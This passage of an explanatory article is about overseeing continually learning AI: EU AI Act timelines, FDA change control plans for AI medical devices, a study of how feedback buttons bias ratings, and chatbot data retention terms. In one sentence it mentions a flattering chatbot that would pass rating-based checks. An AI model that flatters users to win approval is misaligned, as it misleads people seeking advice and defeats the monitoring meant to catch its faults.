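| Article 72 | Monitoring after release | The delay does not name it, and Commission guidance is due by 2 September 2027 |

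The last two articles can have little practical effect yet, because the delay covers the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. For a model that changes a little every week, it is unclear when those changes add up to a significant one.

The Omnibus also makes the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems built by the company that made their underlying general-purpose model. One regulator could then see both how a company trains its model and how it updates the product. National authorities still supervise areas such as regulated products and law enforcement.

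### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed version of the same idea. Its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how the maker of a medical device that uses AI can have future updates approved along with the device. The plan sets out the changes the maker intends, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker does not need a new application for each change in the plan.

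Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary, adds that a plan should state how often updates will occur, whether they are automatic, and whether they will apply to all devices or only some. A change outside the plan may need a new application. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose another way to meet the law.

The maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it every three months on scans from more hospitals, test each update on 2,000 scans that are never used for training, and release the update only if it still finds at least 95% of strokes. The maker has to show this plan to a regulator before following it, unlike most developers covered by the AI Act's recruitment rules.

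Plans of this kind have so far mattered more for occasional updates than for continual learning. The FDA had authorised several by November 2024, but an official said that month that the agency had not yet authorised any device that adapts by itself, Healthcare Dive reported.

The approach would be harder to apply to a chatbot. Doctors can eventually establish whether a patient had a stroke, so the maker can test every update against the same standard. Good relationship advice has no comparable standard, and the flattering model would pass under a plan that used thumbs-up ratings instead. A chatbot's developer could still commit to limits on the faults it can measure, such as how often the model endorses a false claim, and publish the results for each release.

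### What a click on the thumbs means

Monitoring that relies on ratings depends on the design of the rating buttons. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback. They then had 24 eBay staff evaluate a selection of feedback tools, and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype.

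Several of their findings imply that ratings contain biases before any training begins. Products almost always asked for negative feedback, but they asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. Some products accepted only negative feedback on mobile but accepted both kinds on the web. A developer who compared ratings from phones and computers could mistake this for a difference in user satisfaction.

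Participants also disagreed about what they were rating. Even when a screen showed a single generated item, some thought the thumbs referred to that item and others to the whole feature. Interpretations varied more when the AI produced both text and a list of products. A training pipeline that attaches each thumbs-down to the text will sometimes penalise a good paragraph for a bad list. Participants found five-star ratings less clear than thumbs, which fits eBay's earlier experience with star ratings for translated titles.

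Serious problems may be missing from the ratings. Participants readily used the thumbs buttons to rate unhelpful answers, but some who imagined a harmful answer or a technical fault looked for a way to report it or contact customer support. Menus of common complaints did not always mention harm or bias, and some used terms that mean little to most users, such as "overactive refusal". If people report harmful answers elsewhere, a team that reads only thumbs-down data could wrongly conclude that such answers are rare.

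Frik and colleagues recommend high-contrast thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons directly below the answer, a label that says what the rating is about, optional categories and comments, and a separate button for reporting serious problems. Their evidence comes from a small group of eBay users aged 36 to 70 who responded to imagined problems. It is enough to reveal misunderstandings but not to estimate how common they are.

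### Consent and retention

Most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined did not explain what happens to feedback, including whether the company trains on it, who can read it and how much of the conversation goes with it. Some gave this information only after the user had clicked and the product had sent the vote. Many participants expected a thumbs-down to include the answer and the exchange that led to it, but only two mentioned that it might include other data, such as their location or purchase history.

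Rating an answer can affect what a company is allowed to do with a conversation. In 2025 OpenAI trained on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out. If a user who had opted out then rated an answer, OpenAI's terms still allowed it to train on the whole conversation.

In August 2025, Anthropic changed its terms and asked consumer users to choose whether it could train on their chats, with the setting on by default. It extended retention to five years for those who agreed and kept its 30-day policy for the rest. Google let Gemini users turn off activity storage, but still kept their new chats for up to 72 hours. If human reviewers had read a chat, Google could keep it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. Companies revise such terms often, so these may have changed.

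Opting out or deleting a chat usually affects only future training. If a model has already trained on a conversation, the conversation still influences its weights after the stored copy is deleted. To remove that influence reliably, the developer would have to retrain from a checkpoint that predates the conversation, which is rarely practical for one person's request.

Deleting conversations quickly protects users but makes slow harms harder to investigate. If a developer deletes conversations after 30 days, it can't examine the advice behind a complaint that arrives six months later. The developer could partly resolve this conflict by asking a small group of users for explicit permission to keep their conversations longer and contact them again, while deleting everyone else's sooner. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the developer would also need to compare the two groups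 on whatever basic measures it can keep without storing what they wrote.
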